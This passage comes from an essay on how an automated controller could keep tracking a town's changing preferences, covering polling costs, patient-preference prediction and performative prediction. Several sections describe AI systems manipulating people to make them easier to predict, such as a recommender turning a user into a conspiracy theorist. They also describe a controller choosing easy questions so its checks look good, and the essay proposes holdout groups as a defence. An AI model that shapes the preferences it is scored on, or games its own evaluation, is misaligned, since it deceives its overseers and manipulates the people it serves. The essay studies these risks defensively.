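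Besbes and colleagues note that problems like monthly polling usually involve change at a constant rate. Newer work often assumes otherwise. For example, *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) requires average change to vanish over time. The promise of almost perfect tracking therefore depends on change becoming rarer, which would not happen in a town where each wave of newcomers differed from the last.

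### Why checking might never end

If change does become rarer, it seems that the controller could eventually stop asking. There is an argument that it never safely can:

1. The controller can stop only if opinion has stopped moving, or moves only in ways it can predict.
2. The answers it already has fit an opinion that has stopped for good, but also one that is about to move again.
3. Only new answers or choices can show which is true.
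4. A controller that needs to stay accurate therefore always needs more of them.

A long period without a shift in preferences is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. By the rule for clean audits, if 60 monthly checks find no shift, engineers can be 95% confident only that the chance of one is below 5% a month. A 5% monthly chance would mean a 46% chance of at least one shift in the next year. After 20 years of monthly checks without a shift, the upper limit on the yearly chance is still 14%. These limits also assume that the future resembles the period the engineers checked.

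The third step is a little too strong, because some evidence of drift is available without asking people. The town's records show when young families arrive. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method that tracks disagreement between models to detect when a model is getting worse, without needing any true answers. But its guarantee depends on assumptions about how the data change, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the assumptions behind such methods are hard to validate. If the same families come to care more about the library, the records may not change at all.

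The conclusion also has exceptions, because some decisions are final. Once the town has demolished the old library, nobody needs to track support for keeping it. Even when more answers are needed, a few may be enough, and collecting them may not be worthwhile.

### How little checking would do

Suppose each squared point of error costs the town $20 a month in badly chosen services, and each interview costs $10. When polls are small and frequent, the variance of the error is about √(qr), so asking n people a month costs:

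total = 20 × 50√(q/n) + 10n

With q at 1, the combined cost of errors and interviews is lowest, at about $410 a month, when n is about 14. The typical error is then 3.7 points. If the controller never asked, the errors alone would cost $1,200 a month after five years and keep growing.

The best number of interviews is proportional to the cube root of q, so it falls more slowly than drift does. A forecaster that predicted 90% of the variance in monthly movements would cut the number from 14 people to 6, and one that predicted 99.9% would cut it to one or two. The number never reaches zero as long as opinion follows a random walk.

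In a large population, only a tiny share of people need to be asked. If the harm from errors grows in proportion to the number of people affected, a controller serving 500 million people should ask about 11,600 people a month. On average, each person would be asked once in about 3,600 years.

If opinion instead returns to a known average at the rate in the earlier example, the controller would do better never to ask again, unless it had reason to think the average might move. Never asking costs about $105 a month, but the first few interviews would each cost $10 and prevent only about $1 of error.

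A check also has no immediate value if it cannot change the decision. Suppose a poll of 1,000 people puts support for late buses at 60%, and the controller will run them as long as a majority wants them. With q at 1, the chance that support has fallen below half is 0.3% after one year and 2.3% after two. If running the wrong service would waste $50,000 before the next review, a new poll after one year could prevent an expected loss of at most about $150. If the poll costs $1,000, it would not be worth running until nearly two years had passed.

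That schedule relies on q being 1. If q were actually 8, the chance that support had fallen below half after two years would be about 24%. The engineers estimate q from the differences between successive polls, so if the controller stops polling, they can no longer tell whether opinion has begun to move faster. Even the 14 interviews a month would reveal a 20-point shift in about five months, with the CUSUM's allowance and threshold scaled up for such small polls.

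## What asking a few people leaves out

Fourteen interviews a month can keep the controller's estimate of support for late buses roughly right, but the same method would be almost no help to a doctor deciding whether one unconscious resident should stay on a ventilator.

### Right on average, wrong about a life

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, cite a survey of 1,311 American adults. If they were in a coma with no chance of recovery, 75% would not want doctors to keep them alive. Suppose the town's residents divide the same way, so that 5,000 of the 20,000 would want life support. The controller's model predicts that only 2,000 would, and it is right about half of those:

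| | Want life support | Don't want it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts they want it | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Model predicts they don't | 4,000 | 14,000 | 18,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |

The engineers ask a random sample of 1,000 residents and use the answers to correct the model's estimate for the town from 10% to about 25%. A hospital could use the new figure to plan how many beds it needs, but the model's prediction for each resident hasn't changed. If all the residents eventually fell into such a coma, a controller that acted on these predictions would withdraw life support from 4,000 people who wanted it and continue it for 1,000 who didn't. The engineers know that the model's list of 2,000 is 3,000 names too short, but they don't know whose names are missing. A larger sample would make the 25% more precise without identifying anyone outside the sample.

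The controller could instead assume that each person has a 25% chance of wanting life support and weigh the two possible errors. If wrongly withdrawing life support is more than three times as bad as wrongly continuing it, the best rule is to keep everyone alive, against the wishes of 15,000 people. That may be the right rule for patients whose wishes nobody knows, but it is a poor substitute for asking residents while they can still answer.

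Prediction is more useful when nobody can ask the patient, because the usual alternative is also unreliable. In 16 studies that Shalowitz and colleagues discuss, relatives and other stand-ins correctly predicted patients' choices in hypothetical scenarios about 68% of the time. Talking about the patient's wishes beforehand did not make them more accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues compared the stand-ins with the simple rule that people want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the stand-ins 78.4%.

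Predictions can be highly accurate overall and still fail on the cases that matter most. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* compares whether 200 patients would want a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke with what their stand-ins predicted. The stand-ins were 96% accurate, but they identified only one of the five patients who would have refused the drug. Answering "yes" for everyone would have been 97.5% accurate but missed all five.

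A model trained on a patient's own writing might do better. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend this idea and cite an early prototype that was up to 70.6% accurate, about as good as the people who typically decide for patients. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if a patient's records contain evidence of their wishes, people can read it for themselves, and if the records contain none, the model can at best predict from what similar people want. But a model might combine hundreds of weak clues that no doctor has time to read. Nobody can confirm its prediction with an unconscious patient, so researchers have to test such models on people who can still answer.

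Shalowitz and colleagues also suggest letting people say in advance whether they would want a relative to decide for them or a statistical prediction to be used instead. A resident who chose the prediction would still have made the decision that mattered to her.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, tested eleven language models and found that adding personal details sometimes made predictions about individuals more accurate but predictions about the group as a whole less accurate.

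### Options missing from the questionnaire

The town's survey offers late buses or evening library hours, but not a shared taxi that leaves the town centre at ten, because nobody thought of one. A resident who would have liked the taxi best ticks "buses", and the engineers count her as a supporter of buses. The survey may accurately measure which of the two options residents prefer, and asking all 20,000 residents the same question would not reveal the mistake.

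An open question would help, but mostly with options that residents already have in mind. Lists of prices have a similar weakness. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, point out that surveys in which people compare products can usually test only a few prices, so researchers may misjudge anyone who would pay more than the highest or less than the lowest. Researchers can measure what people will really pay only when there is a finished product to sell, so somebody has to run the taxi to find out what it is worth to residents.

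A different problem arises if the controller chooses the questions. Suppose it makes 100 kinds of decision, and its predictions are off by 2 points on 80 of them and by 20 points on the other 20. If the engineers pick questions at random, they will find an average error of about 5.6 points. If the controller picks only from the 80, they will find an error of 2 points, however many people they ask. This can happen without any intent to deceive, for example if the controller asks about the subjects on which it has the most data.

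The controller can also influence the answers through wording. "Should the library open in the evening?" will probably get more support than "Should the library open in the evening and close on Saturdays?"

The engineers could protect the check by picking decisions at random from a full log of what the controller decided and having someone else write the questions about them. But the log would omit anything the controller never treated as a decision, such as keeping the library's closing time at five for years, so residents would also need a way to add their own questions.

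### When the answer costs something

People often say they would pay more for something than they actually pay, which economists call hypothetical bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) covers 83 comparisons from 28 studies, all of which used the same method to measure the stated and actual amounts. In the median comparison, people stated 1.35 times what they paid. The mean ratio was 2.60 because a few ratios were very large, up to 25.

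The gap tended to grow with the amount. In the simplest of Murphy and colleagues' statistical models, people who say they would pay $7.18 actually pay $3.89, and people who say $26.55 pay $10.24. They warn that such results depend heavily on the choice of model, and another of their estimates shows almost no gap at $10.

Later reviews give different estimates of the bias. Schmidt and Bijmolt found an average overstatement of 21% in 77 studies of consumer goods. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 462 observations from 87 studies, found that people overstate by a factor of about two. The kind of good may explain some of the difference, since Murphy and colleagues found weak evidence that the bias is larger for public goods than for things people buy for themselves.

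This uncertainty could change a decision. Suppose households say that they would pay $40 a year for evening library hours, which would cost $25 per household:

| Assumed overstatement | What households would really pay |
|---|---|
| None | $40 |
| 21% | $33 |
| 1.35 times | $30 |
| 2 times | $20 |

The library is worth opening on every assumption except the last, and the last is quite plausible for a public service.

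Changing the format of the question does not reliably fix the bias. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options, for example by accepting or rejecting a price, than when they named an amount. But Schmidt and Bijmolt found that inferring what people would pay from their choices among several products overstated the true amount by about 10 percentage points more than asking them directly did.

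Surveys may still be good at ranking services. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier research that found a correlation of 0.89 between hypothetical and market behaviour, so when people say they value one thing more than another, they usually do.

The engineers could measure the amount by opening the library in the evening for three months and selling passes to 300 randomly chosen residents. Hypothetical bias is therefore a reason to have some people make choices with real costs, but not everyone. Such a trial works less well when a service's value depends on how many others use it. An evening chess club open only to the 300 could fail even if the whole town would have enjoyed it.

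### Preferences that choosing may create

When we attribute a survey's error to hypothetical bias, we assume that people have a real preference, which the survey measures badly. Sometimes people may not have a preference until they choose.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that almost everyone knows things about their own circumstances that no central office does, and that society can use this knowledge only if the people who have it make the decisions. A bus driver may know which passengers will happily walk from the next stop on a dry night, although she has never put it into words and no pollster would think to ask.

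Hayek went further in a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002). He argued that people have to discover through competition which things are goods, whereas economists usually assume the list is given. Early results help people decide where to look. If a man with a van starts driving residents home at ten and fills every seat, others learn that there is demand for late transport, and one of them may find a better way to meet it.

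*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses both ideas to defend markets in a future with very capable AI. It distinguishes between eliciting information from people and aggregating it. Computers have made aggregation much easier, and Goldstein and Salib accept that AI will make it easier still. But much of the information that matters is tacit, meaning people can't readily put it into words, and markets elicit it by offering them many products at various prices. Goldstein and Salib add that the information may not even exist until someone faces those prices and chooses.

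The economist James Buchanan made the boldest version of this claim in *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* (1982). He argued that people don't know what they will choose until they take part in a market, so even an omniscient designer could not know those choices or reproduce the market's results.

That conclusion doesn't follow. A woman who hasn't seen a menu yet has no preference among its dishes, but her husband may know that she will order the fish. Buchanan allows an exception if people have no free will, so his argument depends on free choices being unpredictable, and many of them are easy to predict. His argument does support the weaker conclusion that a survey can't find a preference that doesn't exist yet, and that engineers can't test a prediction of it until the person chooses.

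The philosopher Ruth Chang studies choices that are hard even for a well-informed person. Suppose a resident has to decide whether to care for her mother at home or move her to a care home with better nursing. Neither option seems better overall, but they aren't exactly equal either. If they were, a small improvement to one, such as a room with a garden view, would settle the matter, and it doesn't. Chang calls such options "on a par". In a workshop draft, *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025), she proposes designing AI systems so that people respond to these hard choices themselves, because human values evolve through those responses.

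A model might correctly predict that the daughter would choose the care home. But if the controller acted on the prediction, she would never have committed herself to either option. This matters if her commitment has value of its own. A controller designed only for accuracy could ignore her commitment, unless many such commitments together changed people's values in ways it didn't predict.

Psychologists have tested whether choosing changes what people like, though usually with small things. In the classic experiment, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected one's tends to fall. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, warn that researchers kept using this design after others had shown it to be seriously flawed. The flaw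 is that ratings are noisy measures of liking. Suppose someone's true liking is 60 for one poster and 50 for another, but she rates both at 55. She will probably choose the one she really prefers, and her next ratings will tend towards 60 and 50. The new 10-point gap would look like an effect of choosing even though her liking never changed.

An experiment by Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan, described in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, avoids the flaw. Participants thought they were choosing between options that flashed up too briefly to see, but the options were dummies, so the choice could not reflect an existing preference. They still rated the chosen option higher afterwards, but not when they believed that a computer had made the choice.

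People also seem to work out what they like from what they think they chose. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes a taste test in which experimenters secretly switched the jams, and participants then justified a choice they had not made. If the same thing happens with larger decisions, a controller that gives residents exactly what they would have chosen may still leave them with different preferences than if they had chosen for themselves. But results from jam and dummy options are weak evidence about transport or care for the elderly.

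### Better predictors and simulated trials

Better models could make much of this choosing unnecessary. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called Chiron on more than a million answers and other details from people's questionnaires and writing, as well as on published results from experiments. In tests on 15 studies that were not in its training data, Chiron predicted the direction of an effect correctly 90.5% of the time. Its predictions of effect size were off by 0.22 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.25 to 3.90 for general-purpose frontier models.

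A controller with such a model could simulate trials of a hundred transport schemes overnight and try only the best three on real residents. A capable AI system might also think of the shared taxi before any resident did, which would partly solve the problem of missing options. The system would still need the real trials, because an error of 0.22 standard deviations is slightly larger than the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call a small effect, and could make a useless scheme look mildly helpful.

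Chiron was less impressive with individuals. Its average accuracy across 29 kinds of behaviour was 0.504, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for the frontier models. This improvement may continue, but a model that is wrong about half the time should not decide who stays on a ventilator.

Models may also need less personal data than their critics expect. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, trained a model on more than 12 million published distributions of answers from groups in about 40 European countries, without any individual records. On surveys of the kinds it had trained on, it correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. General-purpose frontier models were more accurate on new questions. The published distributions came from people's survey answers,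 so this approach still needs people to answer surveys.

Goldstein and Salib concede that better prediction weakens one traditional argument for democracy. The argument is that if each voter is more likely than not to identify the better of two options, the majority of a large group is even more likely to. With 1,001 independent voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 74% of the time. Adding their votes to a predictor that was right 95% of the time would improve its accuracy little. Goldstein and Salib therefore expect voting to add less to accuracy as technology improves, and they base their case for democracy mainly on other benefits, such as letting people remove bad rulers.

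They do not make the same concession about markets. They argue that even a superintelligent planner could not improve on a market that works perfectly, because such a market already reaches a point where nobody can gain without someone else losing. This doesn't show that the planner would do worse, and they accept that it would have the advantage if it cost less to run. The standard proof also takes people's preferences as given, so the claim that choosing creates preferences needs separate evidence.

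### If everyone else stops choosing

So far, a controller could manage with little human choice. It could ask people about decisions that affect only their own lives, run small trials with real costs, and rely on models for the rest. There is an argument that this would work for a while and then gradually stop working:

1. People learn what they want partly by making decisions and partly by seeing what happens when others make them.
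2. A controller that consults only a small sample takes most of these decisions away from everyone else.
3. The people it samples later will therefore have had less practice, and fewer examples to learn from.
4. Their answers may come to describe a different kind of person from the one whose choices the model first learned to predict.

The engineers would not see the problem in their statistics, because each new sample would still be a random draw from the town, with the same margin of error. At 14 interviews a month, the average resident would be asked about late buses once every 119 years. The engineers could give the same few hundred residents regular practice at deciding, but this panel would become less and less like the other residents, who would get no practice.

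A few hundred shoppers can show which of two loaves they prefer, but there are two loaves to compare only because thousands of other customers keep two bakeries open. If the controller supplied everyone else's bread, the sampled shoppers would have fewer things to choose between, and no bakers would be trying something new. Goldstein and Salib describe something similar in politics, where democratic institutions force citizens to debate and contest one another's values if they want to get anything done. A pollster who interviews one of those citizens benefits from the citizen's arguments with people outside the sample.

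Whether any of this counts as an error depends on what the controller is meant to predict. If residents who have stopped deciding about buses no longer care about them, a poll that shows indifference is correct. A controller meant only to satisfy people's current wishes would be no less accurate, and the residents might even be easier to predict. The argument applies to a controller meant to predict what people would choose if they had some experience of choosing, because taking over their decisions leaves fewer people with that experience to learn from.

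There are also reasons to doubt the first step. People already have opinions about many things that others decide for them, such as the water supply. Residents who lost control of the bus timetable would still choose their jobs, friends and meals, and what they learned from those choices might carry over to the timetable. The danger would presumably grow as the controller took over more of their lives. The argument also includes no figure for how many people must keep choosing. One neighbourhood in ten might provide enough examples for the others.

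No experiment described here tests the argument on a whole population. The study with dummy options comes closest because it suggests that believing in one's own choice matters, but it involved individuals and one small effect on liking.

A better test would let randomly chosen neighbourhoods set their own timetables and library hours for several years while the controller decided for the others. Researchers would then give both groups the same unfamiliar decision, with real money at stake. If the argument is right, residents without practice would more often have no opinion, change their answers more on a retest, and show a larger gap between what they said and what they chose. The test would need many neighbourhoods, probably in several towns, to distinguish this effect from ordinary local differences. If the unpractised residents did just as well, or caught up after one or two decisions,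 the argument would be much weaker, because the controller could give people practice whenever it needed their judgement.

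## When the model influences the people it is checked against

A poll is an independent check on the model only if the model has not affected residents' answers. But the controller acts on the model's predictions and residents adapt to what it does, so their answers in the next poll may be closer to what the model predicted.

### An error that shrinks by itself

Suppose the model predicts that 60% of residents want late buses when only 50% do. The controller runs the buses, and some residents take evening jobs that depend on them. Before each new poll, opinion moves a fifth of the way towards the model's figure:

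| Round | Model's prediction | Residents who want late buses | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 50.0% | 10.0 points |
| 1 | 60% | 52.0% | 8.0 |
| 2 | 60% | 53.6% | 6.4 |
| 3 | 60% | 54.9% | 5.1 |
| 4 | 60% | 55.9% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 60% | 56.7% | 3.3 |

The error is 10 × 0.8^t points after t rounds. After five rounds, about two-thirds of the error is gone, even though nobody has corrected the model and every poll was accurate.

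If the engineers also move the model a fifth of the way towards residents each round, the two figures meet at 55%. Half the improvement then comes from the model learning and half from residents changing. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) describes the same difficulty in systems that recommend content: when a system keeps learning from its users, it is hard to tell whether it has learned about them, they have changed, or it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

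The change may be harmless. Residents may support the buses because they tried them and found them useful. But the polls would look the same if residents had stopped thinking about the library.

Tomašev and colleagues derive a result that shows how little such a comparison can reveal. In their equations, the assistant pulls the user towards the past while the user adapts to circumstances that change at a steady speed. With their default learning rates, the long-run gaps, measured in steps' worth of change, are:

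| Strength of the assistant's pull | Gap between assistant and user | User's lag behind their circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 steps | 20 steps |
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 40 steps |
| 0.5 | 10 steps | 120 steps |

An engineer who compared only the assistant with the user would rate all three assistants equally. These results describe equations rather than people, but they identify a quantity that the usual check omits.

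### What retraining settles on

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They distinguish two things that engineers might want from such a model:

- A performatively stable model is the best predictor of the people who result from using it, so retraining it on their data changes nothing.
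- A performatively optimal model gets the best score of all, counting the effect that each possible model would have on people.

These can be different models. Suppose the town has two equally common kinds of resident. If the model pushed neither way, 60% of the first kind and 40% of the second would choose late buses. Each prediction moves the true share by a fifth of the prediction's distance from 50%. Perdomo and colleagues' formulas then give these results for the first kind, with mirror-image results for the second:

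| Model | Predicted share | Share who choose buses | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 60% | 62% | 0.2360 |
| Stable | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.2344 |
| Optimal | 66.7% | 63.3% | 0.2333 |

The optimal model's predictions are off by 3.3 points, while the stable model's are exactly right. The optimal model still has a lower squared error because its exaggerated predictions push the two kinds of resident further apart, and people are easier to predict when their choices are less evenly split. The stable model would do better on a calibration check, but a controller scored on squared error would do better with the optimal model.

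Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if:

ε < γ / β

Here ε is how strongly a change in the model changes the population, γ is how sharply the model's loss rises around its lowest point, and β is a limit on how abruptly the slope of the loss can change. If influence is stronger than this, retraining may never settle. Suppose residents avoid any bus that the model predicts will be full. The bus then runs empty, the retrained model predicts an empty bus, everyone gets on, and the cycle repeats. Perdomo's team also proves that stable and optimal models are close together when influence is weak. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later survey, describes extensions to several models that retrain at once and to people who lose trust after bad predictions.

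*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) points out that stability is not always desirable. A patient might have a 50% risk of illness without treatment and a 10% risk with it. If doctors treat patients in proportion to their risk scores, the patient's score could stabilize at 30%. The patient then gets milder treatment than a 50% risk calls for, the risk stays at 30%, and the score looks correct.

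Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, extends the theory to strong influence. Hardt assumes that each outcome is a stable signal, which doesn't depend on the model, plus the model's prediction multiplied by an influence strength. Retraining with a large enough penalty on extreme predictions then converges to a multiple of the stable signal, however strong the influence is. The model learns the relative strengths of people's preferences but may get their overall size wrong. For example, with an influence strength of 0.8 and no penalty, the final predictions are five times the signal. If influence is stronger on some issues than others, the relative strengths can be wrong too.

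Hardt also shows that engineers can measure the influence with two rounds of retraining. Suppose the model predicts 60%, the next poll finds 44%, the engineers retrain the model to predict 44%, and the following poll finds 40.8%. Lowering the prediction by 16 points lowered the poll result by 3.2 points, so the influence strength is 3.2/16, or 0.2. This implies that 42% of residents would want late buses if the model did not sway them either way.

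This calculation fails when people also drift. If support had fallen by another 4 points for unrelated reasons before the last poll, the engineers would calculate an influence strength of 0.45. Even without drift, they would need large polls, because the second change was smaller than the typical error of a poll of 100 people.

### Making people easier to predict

A system can become more accurate by predicting people better or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a small test of when a learning program makes what it predicts easier to predict. The program predicts two random numbers that are each zero on average, so the most accurate prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other varies less in the next round.

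Programs that learned in the ordinary way almost never made a worse prediction now to get an easier task later. Krueger and colleagues then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. In large groups, the programs often learned to make this trade. Each copy still learned only from its current errors, but the selection between copies favoured those that influenced their later tasks.

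Engineers make a similar selection whenever they try several versions of a model and keep the one with the best record. Some versions may have good records because residents changed to fit them. Even without selection, a program in a second test that optimised only its immediate reward settled on investing in later rounds in three of five runs, because it treated a correlation between its successive actions as a benefit.

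*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* proves that a system that plans ahead can do best by changing what a person wants. Suppose the person's wishes at each step determine the system's score for that step, and the system can permanently change those wishes. If it would earn a higher average score after the change than it could by leaving the person alone, every best strategy over a long enough period includes making the change.

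In the paper's example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first conspiracy video scores −100 because Bob dislikes it, but once he is converted, each later one scores +100. The system's total score is back to zero after the second video and positive from the third on. Retraining the system on Bob's new preferences would not help, because he now asks for more of these videos. Limiting how far ahead the system plans would remove its incentive to convert him, but not others, such as the incentive to show clickbait, which is rewarded at the first click.

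The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds that each one either can reward unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious objective allows influence only if every version of the person that could result would prefer that influence to having no system. In Bob's case, the system can meet this condition only by doing nothing.

A controller scored on accuracy can therefore cope with drift either by doing more interviews or by making people change less. With the costs assumed earlier, errors and interviews together cost the town about $410 a month when opinion typically moves by 1 point a month. If the controller halved that movement, the cost would fall to about $260, with 9 interviews a month instead of 14. It would not have to persuade anyone, because residents who have fewer options, or who hear about fewer alternatives, also give it less to predict.

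### Evidence from simulations and people

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that social media already works this way. An algorithm that maximises clicks does best by changing users so that their clicks are more predictable, and people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. The incentive is real, but it doesn't prove that existing systems change users in this way. Learning what people already like may improve predictions so much more easily that any gain from changing them is negligible.

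Most of the evidence for the mechanism comes from simulations. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service and again compared ordinary training with selection between copies. Over 20 trials, selection made the recommender more accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, selection caused extra change in users' interests only if the recommenders were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that stronger predictors may be more prone to the problem. The simulation assumed that showing people an article increases their interest in its topic, so it provides evidence about how algorithms exploit influence but not about how easily people are influenced.

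*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses simulated users to test a way of predicting a recommender's influence before its release. The researchers trained a model on past interactions, and it estimated well how users' preferences would respond to a new recommender. Designers could then penalise shifts beyond some safe range, such as the changes users would go through anyway. In a real town, though, estimating those natural changes takes data from people the controller has not already influenced.

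Experiments show that AI can change people's opinions. Tomašev and colleagues cite one in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy, and another in which GPT-4, given basic demographic facts about people, was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. In a third, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The third effect was arguably good. None of the three experiments tested whether a system would change people to make them predictable.

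Evidence from real services is harder to interpret. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) uses public data to investigate whether Amazon's book recommendations have made it harder for users to change their preferences. Even a clear trend wouldn't prove that the recommendations caused it, because the data don't include how the same readers would have behaved without them.

### Answers that come from machines

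A poll can also agree with the model because some of its respondents are machines. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an automated respondent, built by Westwood, that gave coherent, plausible answers and evaded the tools researchers use to detect bots. In January 2026, Westwood told Mother Jones that at least 4% of responses in a recent experiment on a major survey platform were nonhuman. That is enough to reverse a close result. If 48% of the real respondents want late buses and the automated 4% all choose them, the poll shows a majority of just over 50%.

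Other researchers dispute how common this is. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood's article and two later ones overstate their case and conflate distinct risks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports on a study that found they were not yet doing so. Two of that study's authors work for Prolific, which supplies survey participants, and a third has advised it. An outside expert still called the analysis rigorous, but she warned of a broader problem that includes people using language models to give fraudulent answers.

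Those people are a particular danger to rectification. In the earlier example, the model predicted that 61% of a sample of 500 residents wanted late buses, and 42% did. Suppose that a random 30% of the sample had let a chatbot answer, and that it gave the same answers as the controller's model:

| | Honest answers | 30% copied from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Support for late buses in the poll | 42% | 47.7% |
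| Model's apparent error | 19 points | 13.3 points |
| Correlation between predictions and answers | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Apparent effective sample size | 570 | 700 |

The copied answers hide part of the model's error and make the model look more informative, so the engineers would give it more weight. A chatbot built on a different language model would instead add its own errors, which might be easier to notice.

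Pew Research Center recruits its participants by selecting home addresses at random, which keeps out automated respondents but cannot stop a real person from consulting a chatbot. The engineers could interview residents face to face instead. If that raised the cost of an interview from $10 to $80, the cheapest plan would include only three or four interviews a month, and the combined monthly cost of errors and interviews would double to about $810.

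### Keeping some people out of reach

Engineers can't tell from people's real answers alone how much the model has influenced those people, so they need a comparison. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* defines influence as a difference from how people's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. Engineers can try to observe that alternative by keeping a holdout group that the model does not influence.

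Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues developed the method for medical risk scores. When a score leads doctors to treat high-risk patients, fewer of them fall ill, so a new score based on the results would underestimate their risk. The remedy is to choose some patients at random, treat them without using the score, and build the next score from their results. Patients who received a score but no treatment can't be used instead, because doctors had reasons for not treating them.

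The cost falls on the people in the holdout group. If each of them loses a by going without the score, and everyone else loses b/n because the score is based on only n people, the total loss in a large population of N people is about:

loss = a × n + b × N / n

This is smallest when n = √(bN/a), so the best holdout group grows with the square root of the population. If the best size were 200 people in the town, or 1% of residents, it would be about 32,000 in a population of 500 million, or 0.006%. Haidar-Wehbe's team estimated that the best holdout group for a score predicting pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, was 10,271 out of 400,000 pregnancies over five years, or about 2.6%.

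Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that having no holdout group can be less ethical than having one, because without one everyone gets a less accurate score. They accept that this argument fails where leaving even one person without the score would be unacceptable. The holdout group can also stop being independent if doctors learn how the score behaves and apply what they have learned to patients who don't have a score. Using separate doctors for the two groups would reduce this problem.

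Randomised exposure is less disruptive, because nobody has to live without the controller. The engineers could show the model's recommendation to a random half of residents before they choose between services, or run the late buses in randomly chosen months. The difference between the two halves, or between the months, measures the influence of that one recommendation or service. However, some residents temporarily get the option the model ranks lower. The method also misses influence that builds up over years or reaches everyone at once, because both halves share it.

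The engineers could instead pay an outside pollster to choose the questions, draw the sample and keep the answers from the controller until it has made its predictions. This prevents the controller from choosing easy questions or training on the test answers, but it gives the pollster access to residents' data, and the residents interviewed are still the ones the controller has influenced. The pollster may influence them too, because asking people what they prefer can shape their preferences, as Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment*. They propose treating alignment as a problem of governing how AI changes people's preferences, which would make measuring that change a central task.

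### How large and how free

The engineers would need about 2,130 answers each from a holdout group and from everyone else to measure the difference between them to within 3 percentage points, or about 770 from each to measure it to within 5 points. These figures assume that the engineers can hold out individuals at random and that nobody in one group affects anyone in the other.

That is unlikely in a town, where residents talk to their neighbours and use the same buses. The engineers would have to hold out whole neighbourhoods, whose residents tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between two neighbours' answers is just 0.02, interviewing everyone in a large neighbourhood gives no more information about the whole population than interviewing 50 randomly chosen people, which leaves a margin of error of 14 points. Estimating the uninfluenced share within 3 points would take more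 than 21 such neighbourhoods, and the town has only ten. The engineers would need to hold out neighbourhoods in many towns, because adding separate communities improves the estimate more than interviewing more people in each one.

If the controller's influence spreads to the holdout group, the controller will look less influential than it is. For example, if it has moved opinion by 10 points in the rest of the town, and holdout residents have absorbed 70% of that change through friends, employers and local news, the engineers will find a difference of only 3 points. Surveying more people would measure that difference more precisely but wouldn't reveal the other 7 points.

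Changing the members of the holdout group doesn't solve this. If the engineers choose new people each year, the newcomers bring opinions that formed under the controller. If they keep the same people for decades, the group ages and its experience diverges from everyone else's. A difference between the group and other residents would then be hard to interpret. It wouldn't necessarily be a fault, because the other residents may have changed their minds after the controller gave them better information.

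The group also needs real freedom to choose differently. A neighbourhood that sets its own timetable, but only from routes the controller designed, will still reflect the controller's choices. Its residents would need their own budget, some services the controller doesn't run and news it doesn't select. The engineers should set up such places before the controller's influence reaches everyone. Switching the controller off for a month later on would not have the same effect, because residents would keep the habits and opinions they had formed while it was running.

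## Whether a controller has reason to keep human decisions

A controller that wants an independent check on its model has a reason to let a few neighbourhoods run their own affairs. An argument for letting the whole town do so needs six premises:

1. The controller's aims depend on what people want.
2. People change, so the controller keeps needing fresh evidence of what they want.
3. Only living people can supply that evidence.
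4. They supply it better by making decisions that the controller has to follow than by answering its questions.
5. A few people can't supply enough of it.
6. The evidence is worth more to the controller than the control it gives up to get it.

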